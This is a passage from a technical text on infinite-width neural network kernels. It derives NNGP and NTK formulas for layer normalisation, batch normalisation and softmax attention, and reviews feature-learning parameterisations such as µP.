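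What remains is the factor $1/\sigma(x)$, which tends to $1/\sqrt{K(x,x)}$. It multiplies the gradient of every parameter below the layer, so

$$\Theta_{\text{LN}}(x,x')=\frac{\Theta(x,x')}{\sqrt{K(x,x)\,K(x',x')}}.$$

*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) gives a different formula in its table of kernels, with $\sqrt{\Theta(x,x)\,\Theta(x',x')}$ in the denominator. That formula is wrong because layer normalisation divides by the size of the preactivations, which $K$ measures, and not by the size of the gradients. Google's source code matches the derivation, dividing both kernels by the same square root of NNGP variances.

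We can test the printed formula on the ReLU network with two hidden layers and inputs $60^\circ$ apart. Its preactivation variances are already 1, so layer normalisation should leave both kernels unchanged. If we insert it before the second ReLU, the correct formula divides by 1, and the NTK relative to its value for identical inputs stays at 0.450. The printed formula halves the contribution of the lower layers and gives $(0.684+0.471\times0.708)/2=0.509$. The error is easy to miss in a shallow network because $\Theta=K$ at the first layer, so the two formulas agree there. Hron and colleagues ran their experiments with Neural Tangents, so the misprint probably did not affect their results.

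In practice, normalisation layers also multiply each normalised unit by a trainable gain and add a trainable offset. Google's version omits both. If the gain starts at 1 and the offset at 0, they leave the NNGP kernel unchanged, but their gradients add terms to the NTK. After the next layer of weights, the gain contributes $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[uv\,\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$ and the offset contributes $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$. For ReLU, $u\,\phi'(u)=\phi(u)$, so with $\sigma_w^2=2$ these terms are $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_0$.

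### Predictions far from the training data

The division by $K$ changes how a trained network extrapolates. In a ReLU network without biases, $\Theta(x,x)$ and $K(x,x)$ both grow like the squared length of the input, so their ratio does not depend on the input's length. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps $\Theta(x,x)$ below a constant for all inputs. Their main theorem covers positively homogeneous activation functions of degree above $\frac12$, and an extension covers almost all popular activation functions.

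A bounded kernel gives bounded predictions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for kernels, the average prediction after training satisfies

$$|\bar f(x)|\le\sqrt{\Theta(x,x)}\;\sqrt{y^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,y},$$

where $y$ is now the vector of training targets. The second factor depends only on the training data. Without layer normalisation, Ziomek and colleagues show that some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit.

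They checked this on finite ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units, trained on points from a sine curve, a line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the plain networks continued in a straight line, while the networks with layer normalisation levelled off. The position of the normalisation made little difference.

The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent from a random start. Ziomek and colleagues show that other parameter settings of a network with layer normalisation can fit the training data equally well but produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. The stability also comes with limits on what the network can learn. Without biases, the output of a ReLU network with layer normalisation depends only on the direction of the input, so the network cannot learn a function that depends on the input's length. Even with biases, it cannot continue a linear trend indefinitely.

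### Batch normalisation

Take a batch of $B$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_B$, and let $h_1,\dots,h_B$ now be the preactivations of a single unit on these inputs. They are jointly Gaussian with covariances $\Sigma_{ij}=K(x_i,x_j)$. Batch normalisation uses their own mean $\bar h$ and standard deviation $s$, so the next NNGP kernel is

$$K_{\text{new}}(x_i,x_j)=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\left[\phi\Bigl(\frac{h_i-\bar h}{s}\Bigr)\phi\Bigl(\frac{h_j-\bar h}{s}\Bigr)\right]+\sigma_b^2,\qquad s^2=\frac1B\sum_{k=1}^B(h_k-\bar h)^2.$$

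The batch mean $\bar h$ and standard deviation $s$ are computed separately for each unit over $B$ preactivations, so they stay random and differ from unit to unit however wide the network is. Both depend on all $B$ preactivations, so the expectation is a $B$-dimensional integral. It doesn't depend on the previous layer's $\sigma_w$ or $\sigma_b$, because dividing by $s$ cancels the scale of the weights and subtracting $\bar h$ removes the bias, which shifts the whole batch equally.

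In the extreme case of a batch of two, the normalised values are $1$ and $-1$ in random order whatever the inputs are, so the kernel contains no information about the inputs.

In a batch of three examples, the kernel between two inputs depends on the third. Suppose $\phi(u)=u$, $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_b=0$, all three examples have variance 1, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation 0.5. If the third example has correlation 0.5 with both, the new covariance between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $-0.5$. If its correlation with both is $-0.5$, the covariance is $-0.19$. Both values are negative because the three normalised numbers must sum to zero. Layer normalisation would give 0.5 in both cases.

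With batch normalisation, the output for an image can depend on the other images in its batch, so there is no kernel $K(x,x')$ for a pair of inputs on their own. A limit still exists, but in Yang's theorem the Gaussian process is defined on batches instead of single inputs. The kernel between two images from different batches of size $B$ involves all $2B$ examples.

The NTK couples the batch in the same way. Write $a_i$ for the activation of example $i$ after normalisation. Each $a_i$ depends on the preactivations of every example, so

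$$\Theta_{\text{new}}(x_i,x_j)=K_{\text{new}}(x_i,x_j)+\sigma_w^2\sum_{k,l=1}^B\Theta(x_k,x_l)\;\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial h_l}\right].$$

For an ordinary activation function, only the term with $k=i$ and $l=j$ is nonzero.

### Reducing the integral

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, reduced the $B$-dimensional integral to a single one for ReLU and other positively homogeneous activation functions. Let $z_i=h_i-\bar h$ be the centred preactivations and $\Sigma^G$ their covariance matrix. Since $s=\|z\|/\sqrt B$ and ReLU lets positive factors through,

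$$\mathbb E\left[\phi\Bigl(\frac{z_i}{s}\Bigr)\phi\Bigl(\frac{z_j}{s}\Bigr)\right]=B\;\mathbb E\left[\frac{\phi(z_i)\phi(z_j)}{\|z\|^2}\right].$$

The difficulty is the denominator, which contains the whole batch. We can replace it using $1/\|z\|^2=\int_0^\infty e^{-t\|z\|^2}dt$. For a fixed $t$, completing the square gives another Gaussian function, with covariance matrix $\Sigma_t=\Sigma^G(I+2t\Sigma^G)^{-1}$. The expectation is therefore

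$$B\int_0^\infty\frac{V_{ij}(\Sigma_t)}{\sqrt{\det(I+2t\Sigma^G)}}\,dt,$$

where $V_{ij}(\Sigma_t)$ is the ordinary ReLU formula for two variables, evaluated at the covariances in $\Sigma_t$. What remains is a one-dimensional integral of an explicit function, which is easy to compute numerically but is not a closed form. For two examples in different batches there are two denominators, so the same method leaves a double integral. For activation functions that are not homogeneous, a Fourier version of the method adds one more integral.

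The kernel has a closed form if every pair of examples in the batch is equally similar. The centred preactivations then point in a uniformly random direction, and any two of them have correlation $-1/(B-1)$, where $B$ is the batch size. After batch normalisation and ReLU, the correlation is $\kappa_1(-1/(B-1))$, which is 0.169 for a batch of 4 and approaches $1/\pi=0.318$ for large batches.

Deep networks approach this special case. In simulations with ReLU, tanh and most other common activation functions, Yang and colleagues found that all pairs in a batch become equally similar with depth, though they proved this only for linear networks. Near that state, each ReLU layer multiplies the remaining differences in covariance between pairs by at most 0.733. Unlike in plain ReLU networks, where all correlations approach 1, the examples stay distinct, but information about which ones were alike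 is lost. With high powers of ReLU, a few examples in the batch instead have much larger activations than the rest.

The Neural Tangents documentation lists layer normalisation among the library's layers and batch normalisation as an example of missing functionality. Each layer applies a formula to the covariance of each pair of inputs and passes the result on. This works for layer normalisation, but batch normalisation requires an integral over a batch. Yang demonstrated separate code for batch normalisation with ReLU on 64 CIFAR-10 images, split into two batches of 32.

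### Gradient growth with depth

Batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially as they travel back through a deep random network. A deep linear network where all pairs of inputs are equally similar shows why. For batch size $B$, the batch variance $s^2$ of a unit is distributed like a chi-squared variable with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, divided by $B-1$. Its mean is 1, but the mean of $1/s^2$ is $(B-1)/(B-3)$, which exceeds 1 because units with small variance count heavily.

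Backpropagation divides the gradient by $s$, which multiplies its squared length by $1/s^2$. It also removes the gradient's component along $z$, which is one of $B-1$ dimensions, so a fraction $(B-2)/(B-1)$ of the squared length remains on average. Together, these two effects multiply the squared length by an average of $(B-2)/(B-3)$ per layer.

Yang and colleagues proved that this is the smallest possible growth rate. For every non-constant activation function that leads to equally similar pairs, the squared gradient grows by a factor above 1 per layer, and only linear functions attain the minimum. No choice of weight variance prevents this growth, because batch normalisation cancels its effect. The table gives the values of their formulas for the two cases.

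| Batch size | Linear network, growth per layer | ReLU network, growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.000 | 3.084 |
| 10 | 1.143 | 1.696 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.483 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1.467 |

Large batches solve the problem for linear networks but not for ReLU. With $\sigma_w=1$, the preactivations in a deep ReLU network have variance $\frac12$ and correlation $1/\pi$ between examples. Subtracting the batch mean removes the shared part and leaves a variance of $\frac12(1-1/\pi)$. In the backward pass, the ReLU halves the squared gradient and the normalisation divides it by that variance, so it grows by a factor of $1/(1-1/\pi)=\pi/(\pi-1)\approx1.467$ per layer, or about 200 million over 50 layers. The NTK of an input with itself is the squared length of a gradient, so it also grows exponentially with depth, whereas in a plain ReLU network it grows linearly.

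Ioffe and Szegedy, who invented batch normalisation, had conjectured that it might keep the singular values of each layer's derivative close to 1. The theorem shows the opposite for random networks. Its calculation assumes gradient independence, which earlier proofs had not justified for batch normalisation because the derivative is unbounded when a batch variance is close to zero. But simulations with 200 ReLU networks of width 1,000 closely matched the predicted growth. The unbounded derivative is also why Yang's first NTK theorem excluded batch normalisation.

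A positive $\varepsilon$ removes the singularity and bounds the slope, so the $1/\sqrt n$ error bound of Agazzi and colleagues, which requires bounded slopes, covers batch normalisation with ReLU. With the common value $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the slope can still reach about 316, so the constant in the bound may be very large.

The growth of the gradients limits the depth at which networks can train. Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 384 on handwritten digits, and those deeper than about 50 layers failed at every batch size. The theory predicted this limit well, up to a constant that they fitted to the experiments. Networks with 10 to 50 layers trained despite large initial gradients. The first step of gradient descent greatly enlarges the weights in the layers with the largest gradients, and batch normalisation then shrinks those gradients in proportion. Making the activation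 functions more nearly linear at initialisation allowed deeper networks to train, as did using a much larger $\varepsilon$, and the gradients stopped exploding when $\varepsilon$ was near 1.

The representations of similar batches also become less alike with depth. Yang and colleagues passed two batches of 64 points, differing in only one point, through a deep linear network and found that their representations soon became almost uncorrelated. They proved that the covariance between batches decays exponentially with depth towards a constant that doesn't depend on the inputs.

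### Large batches and stored statistics

Batch normalisation does not necessarily become as simple as layer normalisation when the batch is very large. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives one formula for both layers in the limit of infinite width and infinite data. In that limit, layer normalisation has one mean and variance for each input, while batch normalisation has one mean and variance for each unit. The batch statistics no longer depend on which examples were drawn, but they can still vary randomly between units.

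The variance of a unit over the data is a weighted sum of squared independent Gaussians, with the eigenvalues of the centred kernel as weights. It is nearly constant only if many eigenvalues contribute and none dominates. For example, in a network with one scalar input and no bias, unit $i$ computes $h_i(x)=w_ix$. Its standard deviation over the data is $|w_i|$ times that of $x$, so it is random even for an infinite batch because $w_i$ is random.

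If it is nearly constant, the kernel again needs only a two-dimensional integral. We first centre the covariances over the data distribution,

$$K_c(x,x')=K(x,x')-\mathbb E_y[K(x,y)]-\mathbb E_y[K(y,x')]+\mathbb E_{y,y'}[K(y,y')],$$

then divide by the average of $K_c(y,y)$, and apply the usual dual activation. ReLU then has a closed form given these averages. The kernel still depends on the dataset, and unlike layer normalisation it divides all inputs by the same number, so differences in length survive.

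At test time, networks normally replace the batch statistics with values stored during training, so that a prediction doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch. Each unit then subtracts one fixed number and divides by another, and the network has an ordinary kernel for pairs of inputs. However, the stored values and the preactivations depend on the same random weights, so they are not independent. If the stored values come from one training batch, the kernel between two test inputs is an integral over $B+2$ variables. If they are averages over many batches, they approach the mean and variance over the whole dataset, and the large-batch formula applies under the same condition.

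Stored statistics also simplify the derivative. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* treats the statistics as fixed, so each preactivation affects only its own normalised value, with slope $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$. This derivative is correct at test time. During training, gradients also flow through the batch mean and variance, so an NTK computed with fixed statistics doesn't describe how the network learns.

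## Softmax attention

Attention is the central operation of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average over all positions, using weights that the network computes from the input. With the standard scaling of these weights, the infinite-width limit either has no fixed kernel or has one without a known formula. A different scaling gives a closed form but changes what attention does.

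### Scores that stay random

Let an input have $T$ positions, here called tokens, and let $y(a)$ be the vector of $n$ activations at token $a$. An attention layer multiplies $y(a)$ by three random matrices to get a *query* $q(a)$, a *key* $k(a)$ and a *value* $v(a)$. Queries and keys have $d$ entries, where $d$ grows with the width. The layer then computes

$$G(a,i)=\frac{q(a)\cdot k(i)}{\sqrt d},\qquad A(a,i)=\frac{e^{G(a,i)}}{\sum_j e^{G(a,j)}},\qquad f(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}A(a,i)\,v(i).$$

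The *score* $G(a,i)$ measures how well the query of token $a$ matches the key of token $i$. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A layer usually runs $H$ such computations, called *heads*, in parallel, each with its own matrices. It then multiplies each head's output by another random matrix and adds the results. We divide this sum by $\sqrt H$ and set all weight variances so that no constants appear below.

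As in the section on convolution, $C(i,j)$ is the covariance between the activations at position $i$ of $x$ and position $j$ of $x'$. We write $C_x(i,j)$ when both positions belong to $x$. A score is a sum of $d$ products with mean zero, divided by $\sqrt d$, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian. For two inputs, the covariance is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[G_x(a,i)\,G_{x'}(b,j)\bigr]=C(a,b)\,C(i,j),$$

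where one factor comes from the queries and the other from the keys.

The scores form a $T\times T$ table whose size does not grow with the width. No later step averages over more and more of these scores, so they stay random at infinite width, and so do the weights. Every unit of the head's output uses the same weights. If we average the squared output at token $a$ over all units, the law of large numbers removes the randomness of the values, but the result

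$$\sum_{i,j}A(a,i)\,A(a,j)\,C_x(i,j)$$

is still random.

Averaging over units gives a deterministic kernel in batch normalisation because each unit has its own random statistics. All units of an attention head share the same randomness, so only averaging over heads can remove it. Hron and colleagues illustrated this with random attention layers of dimension 1,000. The outputs of a single head clearly deviated from a Gaussian distribution, while those of a layer with 100 heads did not.

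### Scores that become constant

Yang avoided the problem by dividing the scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. Each score is then an average, which converges to a constant, so the master theorem for tensor programs applies. Yang argued that the usual scaling works only if the products of query and key entries average to zero, because otherwise the scores grow like $\sqrt d$. This condition holds for independent random matrices but may not hold for trained ones.

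At initialisation, however, the constant is zero if the query and key matrices are independent. All weights then equal $1/T$, and

$$K_{\text{new}}(a,b)=\frac1{T^2}\sum_{i,j}C(i,j)$$

for every $a$ and $b$. This is the kernel of global average pooling. Language models usually also mask the scores so that a token puts no weight on later tokens. In that case, token $a$ receives the plain average of the first $a$ values.

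Hron and colleagues proposed using the same matrix for queries and keys. The score $G(a,i)$ then tends to $C_x(a,i)$, so a token puts more weight on tokens similar to itself. With $S_x(a,i)$ for the softmax of row $a$ of $C_x$, the kernel is

$$K_{\text{new}}(a,b)=\sum_{i,j}S_x(a,i)\;C(i,j)\;S_{x'}(b,j).$$

This kernel has a closed form because the softmax is an elementary function of covariances from the layer below. Computing it requires the covariances within each input as well as those between the two inputs, as with max-pooling.

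The NTK also has a closed form:

$$\Theta_{\text{new}}(a,b)=2K_{\text{new}}(a,b)+\sum_{i,j}S_x(a,i)\;\Theta(i,j)\;S_{x'}(b,j).$$

The output matrices and the value matrices each contribute one copy of $K_{\text{new}}$. The query and key matrices contribute nothing, because the squared gradient with respect to them shrinks like $1/d$. In this limit, gradient descent therefore trains the network without changing its attention weights.

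### Infinitely many heads

The other way to get a Gaussian process is to keep the factor $1/\sqrt d$ and let the number of heads go to infinity along with the widths. Given the activations below, the heads are independent and identically distributed, so the central limit theorem applies to the sum over heads. Hron and colleagues proved that both the NNGP kernel and the NTK converge, and that the NNGP kernel is

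$$K_{\text{new}}(a,b)=\sum_{i,j}C(i,j)\;\mathbb E\bigl[A_x(a,i)\,A_{x'}(b,j)\bigr].$$

This limit is more expressive than the one with constant weights. Constant weights always give the pair $(i,j)$ a product of two numbers, one for each input. A convolution of width $q$ gives weight $1/q$ to each pair at equal offsets from $a$ and $b$, and zero to all other pairs. Hron and colleagues proved that no constant attention weights can reproduce this rule, but that random ones can. For example, if each head puts all its weight on one of the $q$ offsets, chosen at random, averaging over heads gives exactly the convolution rule. However, the scores would need a special distribution rather than the Gaussian one that random queries and keys produce.

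The expectation has no known closed form. It involves two rows of $T$ scores, and since the softmax depends only on differences within a row, it is an integral over $2(T-1)$ variables. With two tokens, the softmax is the logistic sigmoid of one difference, so the integral is the dual activation of the sigmoid, which also has no known closed form.

A softmax weight is the probability that one score is the largest after we add independent Gumbel noise to every score. If we used Gaussian noise instead, as in the derivation of the error-function kernel, all the variables would stay jointly Gaussian, and the expectation would be an orthant probability of dimension $2(T-1)$, as for max-pooling over $T$ positions without a ReLU. Even this modified attention has a general closed form only for $T=2$ tokens.

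In practice, the kernel requires Monte Carlo sampling. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) uses the product form of the score covariance to sample efficiently. One way to do this is to collect the covariances of all $2T$ tokens of both inputs in a matrix $M=LL^\top$, draw a $2T\times2T$ matrix $Z$ of independent standard Gaussians, and compute $LZL^\top$. The two diagonal $T\times T$ blocks of this product are score tables for the two inputs with the right joint distribution. This takes time proportional to $T^3$, while factorising the covariance matrix of all the scores would take time proportional to $T^6$.

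For $m$ training examples and $N$ samples, a prediction at one new input takes time proportional to $mNT^3$, with an error of order $\sqrt{m/N}$. The time grows linearly with the number of layers, but the error bound grows exponentially. Running a finite transformer takes time proportional to only $T^2$, so the kernel is slower than the network for long inputs.

Hron and colleagues used 2,048 samples per expectation to check the theory on CIFAR-10 images shrunk to $8\times8$ pixels. The kernels of finite random networks with two attention layers approached the predicted kernel as the width and number of networks increased. At full resolution, a layer with one token per pixel and the same number of samples would need about $3\times10^{21}$ operations for the 50,000 training images, even ignoring constant factors.

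### Finitely many heads

Real transformers use the factor $1/\sqrt d$ and a limited number of heads. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) derives the limit for this case. It extends the master theorem so that averages over units converge to an expectation given the scores, and this expectation is random because the scores are random. In the limit, the scores are Gaussian and independent of the values, so each output is a sum of Gaussian values with random weights. Given the scores, the output is Gaussian, but overall it is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

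So the limit exists, but no single kernel determines it. For one attention layer, the outputs have the same covariance as with infinitely many heads, because the heads are uncorrelated, but here the covariance doesn't determine the distribution. A Bayesian prediction would have to average over many possible kernels, one for each draw of the scores, and weight each by how probable it makes the training data.

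Two uncorrelated tokens with variance 1 show how far the limit is from a Gaussian. The scores $G(1,1)$ and $G(1,2)$ are independent standard Gaussians, so their difference $D$ has variance 2, and the weights for token 1 are

$$A(1,1)=\frac1{1+e^{-D}},\qquad A(1,2)=1-A(1,1).$$

Given the scores, one head's output at token 1 is Gaussian with variance

$$V=A(1,1)^2+A(1,2)^2=\tfrac12\bigl(1+\tanh^2(D/2)\bigr).$$

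With $H$ heads, the variance given the scores is the average $\bar V$ of $H$ independent copies of $V$. A Gaussian with variance $\bar V$ has fourth moment $3\bar V^2$. The excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, is therefore

$$\frac{3\,\mathbb E[\bar V^2]}{\mathbb E[\bar V]^2}-3=\frac{3\operatorname{Var}(\bar V)}{\mathbb E[V]^2}=\frac{3\operatorname{Var}(V)}{H\,\mathbb E[V]^2}.$$

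Numerical integration gives $\mathbb E[V]=0.637$ and $\operatorname{Var}(V)=0.0162$. The excess kurtosis is 0.120 for one head and 0.015 for eight.

These numbers are small, but each describes only one output unit. All units share the same $\bar V$, so its fluctuations do not average out in the next layer. The standard deviation of $\bar V$ is 20% of its mean for one head, 7% for eight heads and 2% for 96 heads, as in GPT-3. Longer inputs can produce larger fluctuations, because with $T$ uncorrelated tokens $V$ can lie anywhere between $1/T$ and 1.

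Layer normalisation directly after the attention layer would remove part of this effect. In the limit, it divides each token's output by $\sqrt{\bar V}$, so the output at any single token becomes exactly Gaussian. But the correlations between tokens remain random, so the outputs are still not jointly Gaussian.

Sakai and colleagues tested their theory on four uncorrelated tokens, drawing 50,000 samples for each distribution. With two heads, the output distribution approached the predicted one as the width rose from 16 to 64, 256 and 1,024. At width 256, the prediction fitted well for both 1 and 256 heads. It also fitted in a setup closer to how practitioners build transformers, where the head dimension stayed at 64 and the number of heads grew in proportion to the width, from 1 at width 64 to 16 at width 1,024.

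### Replacing the softmax

Hron and colleagues obtained closed forms for the scaling $1/\sqrt d$ with infinitely many heads by replacing the softmax with a simpler function of each score. If the weights are the scores themselves, the expectation is just their covariance, and

$$K_{\text{new}}(a,b)=C(a,b)\sum_{i,j}C(i,j)^2.$$

The output is linear in each of the four weight matrices (query, key, value and output), so each contributes one copy of $K_{\text{new}}$ to the NTK. The incoming activations appear three times, once each through the query, key and value, and the product rule gives

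$$\Theta_{\text{new}}(a,b)=4K_{\text{new}}(a,b)+\Theta(a,b)\sum_{i,j}C(i,j)^2+2\,C(a,b)\sum_{i,j}C(i,j)\,\Theta(i,j).$$

In this kernel, attention hardly mixes positions. It multiplies every entry of the array by the same number, which measures how similar the two inputs are as a whole. Hron and colleagues remark that a subsequent layer normalisation removes this number. That is true within one input. For two different inputs, a factor of

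$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}C(i,j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}C_x(i,j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}C_{x'}(i,j)^2}}$$

remains, which lies between 0 and 1.

Applying a ReLU to each score also gives a closed form. The correlation between two scores is the product of two token correlations, so for tokens of variance 1 the kernel is

$$K_{\text{new}}(a,b)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}C(i,j)\;\kappa_1\bigl(C(a,b)\,C(i,j)\bigr).$$

The full array needs $T^4$ evaluations of $\kappa_1$ for each pair of inputs, while the identity kernel takes time proportional to $T^2$.

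The table gives the kernels for the two uncorrelated tokens of the earlier example, comparing positions within the same input.

| Attention layer | Token with itself | Token with the other token | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| softmax, $1/d$, independent queries and keys | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| softmax, $1/d$, tied queries and keys | 0.607 | 0.393 | 0.648 |
| softmax, $1/\sqrt d$, infinitely many heads | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.785 |
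| ReLU, $1/\sqrt d$, infinitely many heads | 1 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| identity, $1/\sqrt d$, infinitely many heads | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All three softmax layers make the tokens much more similar, because each output is an average over both tokens. The substitutes have a weaker effect or none, so they do not closely approximate the softmax kernel.

ReLU and the identity work well as replacements for softmax in finite networks. Hron and colleagues trained networks with four convolutional layers and one attention layer on CIFAR-10. With layer normalisation after the attention layer, the best validation accuracy was 71.7% for softmax, 79.0% for ReLU and 79.6% for the identity. Without normalisation, it was 64.1%, 69.7% and 70.5%. In the corresponding kernels, they found no significant advantage of the identity over softmax, but they could test softmax only with the scaling $1/d$.

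### Positional encodings

Attention ignores the order of the tokens. If we shuffle them, the outputs are the same vectors in shuffled order. Transformers therefore usually add or append a *positional encoding* to the activations, a vector that depends only on the position. If the encodings start out random with covariance $R(i,j)$ between positions $i$ and $j$, their effect at infinite width is to replace the incoming array by

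$$\alpha\,C(i,j)+(1-\alpha)\,R(i,j),$$

where $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the content counts.

If the encodings of different positions are independent, $R$ is nonzero only on the diagonal. With tied queries and keys, this only increases the weight that each token puts on itself. Hron and colleagues let $R$ decrease with distance, in proportion to $e^{-\varphi r^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two pixels relative to the size of the image, so nearby pixels receive more weight. For texts of different lengths, $r$ is the difference between relative positions, so the fourth of 7 words and the second of 9 are $\frac47-\frac29$ apart. The encodings can enter the queries, keys and values, or only the queries and keys.

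A further variant, which they call the residual attention kernel, adds a skip connection:

$$K_{\text{new}}(a,b)=\alpha\,C(a,b)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}R(a,i)\,C(i,j)\,R(b,j).$$

Here the attention weights are the fixed numbers $R(a,i)$. They depend on the distance between positions but not on what the image shows there.

In 2020, Hron and colleagues tested these kernels on CIFAR-10 with eight convolutional ReLU layers followed by a single attention layer. In earlier trials, more attention layers had not significantly improved the results.

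| Top layer | NNGP accuracy | NTK accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| flattening | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| global average pooling | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| local average pooling | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| softmax attention, $1/d$, with distance-based encodings | 80.6% | 79.9% |
| residual attention | 80.7% | 80.1% |

At the time, 80.7% was the best result for a fixed kernel without data augmentation or advanced preprocessing. It is nearly three percentage points higher than the result for global average pooling, but only about 0.4 higher than for local average pooling. Residual attention is a smooth kind of local averaging, so these results provide little evidence that weights computed from the content help a kernel. None of the kernels in the table combines the softmax with the standard scaling $1/\sqrt d$.

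The gain on text was also small. In classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, kernel regression on 25,000 training reviews reached 85.0% accuracy when it only averaged the word vectors, 85.8% with dense layers after the averaging, and 86.1% with an attention layer before it. The best system of the time reached 97.4%. Hron and colleagues suspected that high-quality word vectors already contained much of what the extra layers could add.

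With simpler word vectors and 3,200 training reviews, the gaps were larger. The NNGP kernel reached 74.4% with averaging and dense layers, 80.9% with attention, and 81.0% with convolution instead of attention. The models with attention could also contain convolutional layers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of attention.

### Which limit describes a transformer?

Sakai and colleagues object to both Gaussian limits. Dividing by $d$ makes the scores vanish, so the layer no longer compares queries with keys. In their simulations, the scores already clustered tightly around zero at width 256. Letting the number of heads go to infinity keeps the scores random but averages out their effect. In practice, transformers have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than the dimension of their activations.

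The advantage of using infinitely many heads is that the outputs are Gaussian, so they fit into the recursions for all the other layers. The limit therefore covers deep networks that mix attention with dense and convolutional layers, as well as their training by gradient descent. Sakai and colleagues analyse one layer at initialisation. They say that extending the analysis to several layers is challenging and that training adds further difficulties. The next layer would receive a random covariance array instead of a fixed one.

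How much this matters depends more on the number of heads than on the ratio of heads to width. The variance of the random kernel falls as $1/H$, so the infinite-head kernel should describe a single layer much better when it has 96 heads than when it has one. But the two-token example is a mild case, and in a deep network the fluctuations from many layers can add up.

The $1/d$ scaling has the most complete theory. The error bound of Agazzi and colleagues covers attention layers with this scaling, but they note that $1/\sqrt d$ would require a different proof because the scores stay random. The $1/d$ scaling also keeps the scores finite when queries and keys become correlated, which makes it useful in limits where the network learns features. Its weakness is that attention with independent queries and keys is only average pooling at initialization.

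*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) instead treats the heads of a single softmax layer like the units of a wide hidden layer, with both the attention and the value parameters trainable. Only the number of heads goes to infinity, while the dimensions of the tokens, queries and keys stay fixed. At initialisation, the central limit theorem over heads still gives a Gaussian output, but the scores are no longer Gaussian, so the expectation in the kernel changes.

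*Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (2025) lets the number of tokens grow in proportion to the embedding dimension, so the attention matrix grows too. The paper derives the limiting distribution of most of the singular values of one such random matrix. This result describes the attention weights and does not give a kernel between two inputs.

For deep transformers, Davidovich and Ringel use the infinite-head kernel to study which algorithms a network can learn. They say that a transformer captures a task if, after training on inputs up to some length $T_0$, it needs only about $\log(T/T_0)$ further examples to stay accurate at length $T$. Computing the kernel prediction takes about $T^3$ steps, so if an infinitely wide transformer captures a task, an algorithm can solve most instances of it in about $T^3$ steps. The bound falls to about $T^2$ if finite transformers approach the limit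 fast enough. Davidovich and Ringel assume this for the NTK and prove it for a Bayesian version of training.

In their experiments, finite transformers learned sorting and a simple pattern-copying task, but not shortest paths or minimum cuts in graphs, even though the bound allows both. So the kernel's running time can't be the only limit on what transformers learn. Davidovich and Ringel suggest that what very deep networks can learn depends on the fixed points of the kernel recursion, the values it approaches as layers are added. These are simple for dense networks (ReLU correlations, for example, tend to 1), but remain unexplored for transformers.

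## Parameterisations in which the network learns features

The fixed kernels in the previous sections depend on a particular *parameterisation*, the rule for scaling weights and learning rates with width. Under another parameterisation, the same architecture can have an infinite-width limit in which the kernel changes during training and the hidden layers learn features. This limit exists for nearly every standard architecture, but no fixed kernel describes it, and it has explicit formulas only in special cases such as linear networks.

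### Exponents for weights and learning rates

Greg Yang and Edward Hu gave a general scheme for parameterising networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. For a network with hidden layers of width $n$, they write the $l$th weight matrix as $W^l=n^{-a_l}w^l$, where $w^l$ contains the trainable parameters. The entries of $w^l$ start with variance $n^{-2b_l}$, and the learning rate is $\eta n^{-c}$. The exponents $a_l$, $b_l$ and $c$ define the parameterisation.

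The entries of $W^l$ start with typical size $n^{-(a_l+b_l)}$. The multiplier $n^{-a_l}$ acts twice during training, once in the gradient and once when $w^l$ is converted back to $W^l$, so the effective learning rate for $W^l$ is $\eta n^{-c-2a_l}$.

| Parameterisation | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard, reduced learning rate | $a=0,\ b=0$ | $a=0,\ b=\frac12$ | $a=0,\ b=\frac12$ | 1 |
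| NTK | $a=0,\ b=0$ | $a=\frac12,\ b=0$ | $a=\frac12,\ b=0$ | 0 |
| µP | $a=-\frac12,\ b=\frac12$ | $a=0,\ b=\frac12$ | $a=\frac12,\ b=\frac12$ | 0 |

The last row is the *maximal update parameterisation* (µP). At initialisation it differs from the other two only in the output weights, which have size $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Its effective learning rate is proportional to $n$ for the input weights, independent of $n$ for the hidden weights and proportional to $1/n$ for the output weights.

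Common software libraries use the standard parameterisation with a learning rate that does not depend on width ($c=0$), so the output after a single step diverges as width grows. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows why with the linear network $f(x)=V^\top Ux$. One step of gradient descent adds a multiple of $U$ to $V$, so the new output contains $U^\top U$, a sum of $n$ positive terms. A learning rate proportional to $1/n$ prevents this, but then the network has a fixed kernel in the infinite-width limit.

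### One gradient step under two scalings

A network with one hidden layer, a scalar input and no biases shows the difference between NTK scaling and µP. The two versions are

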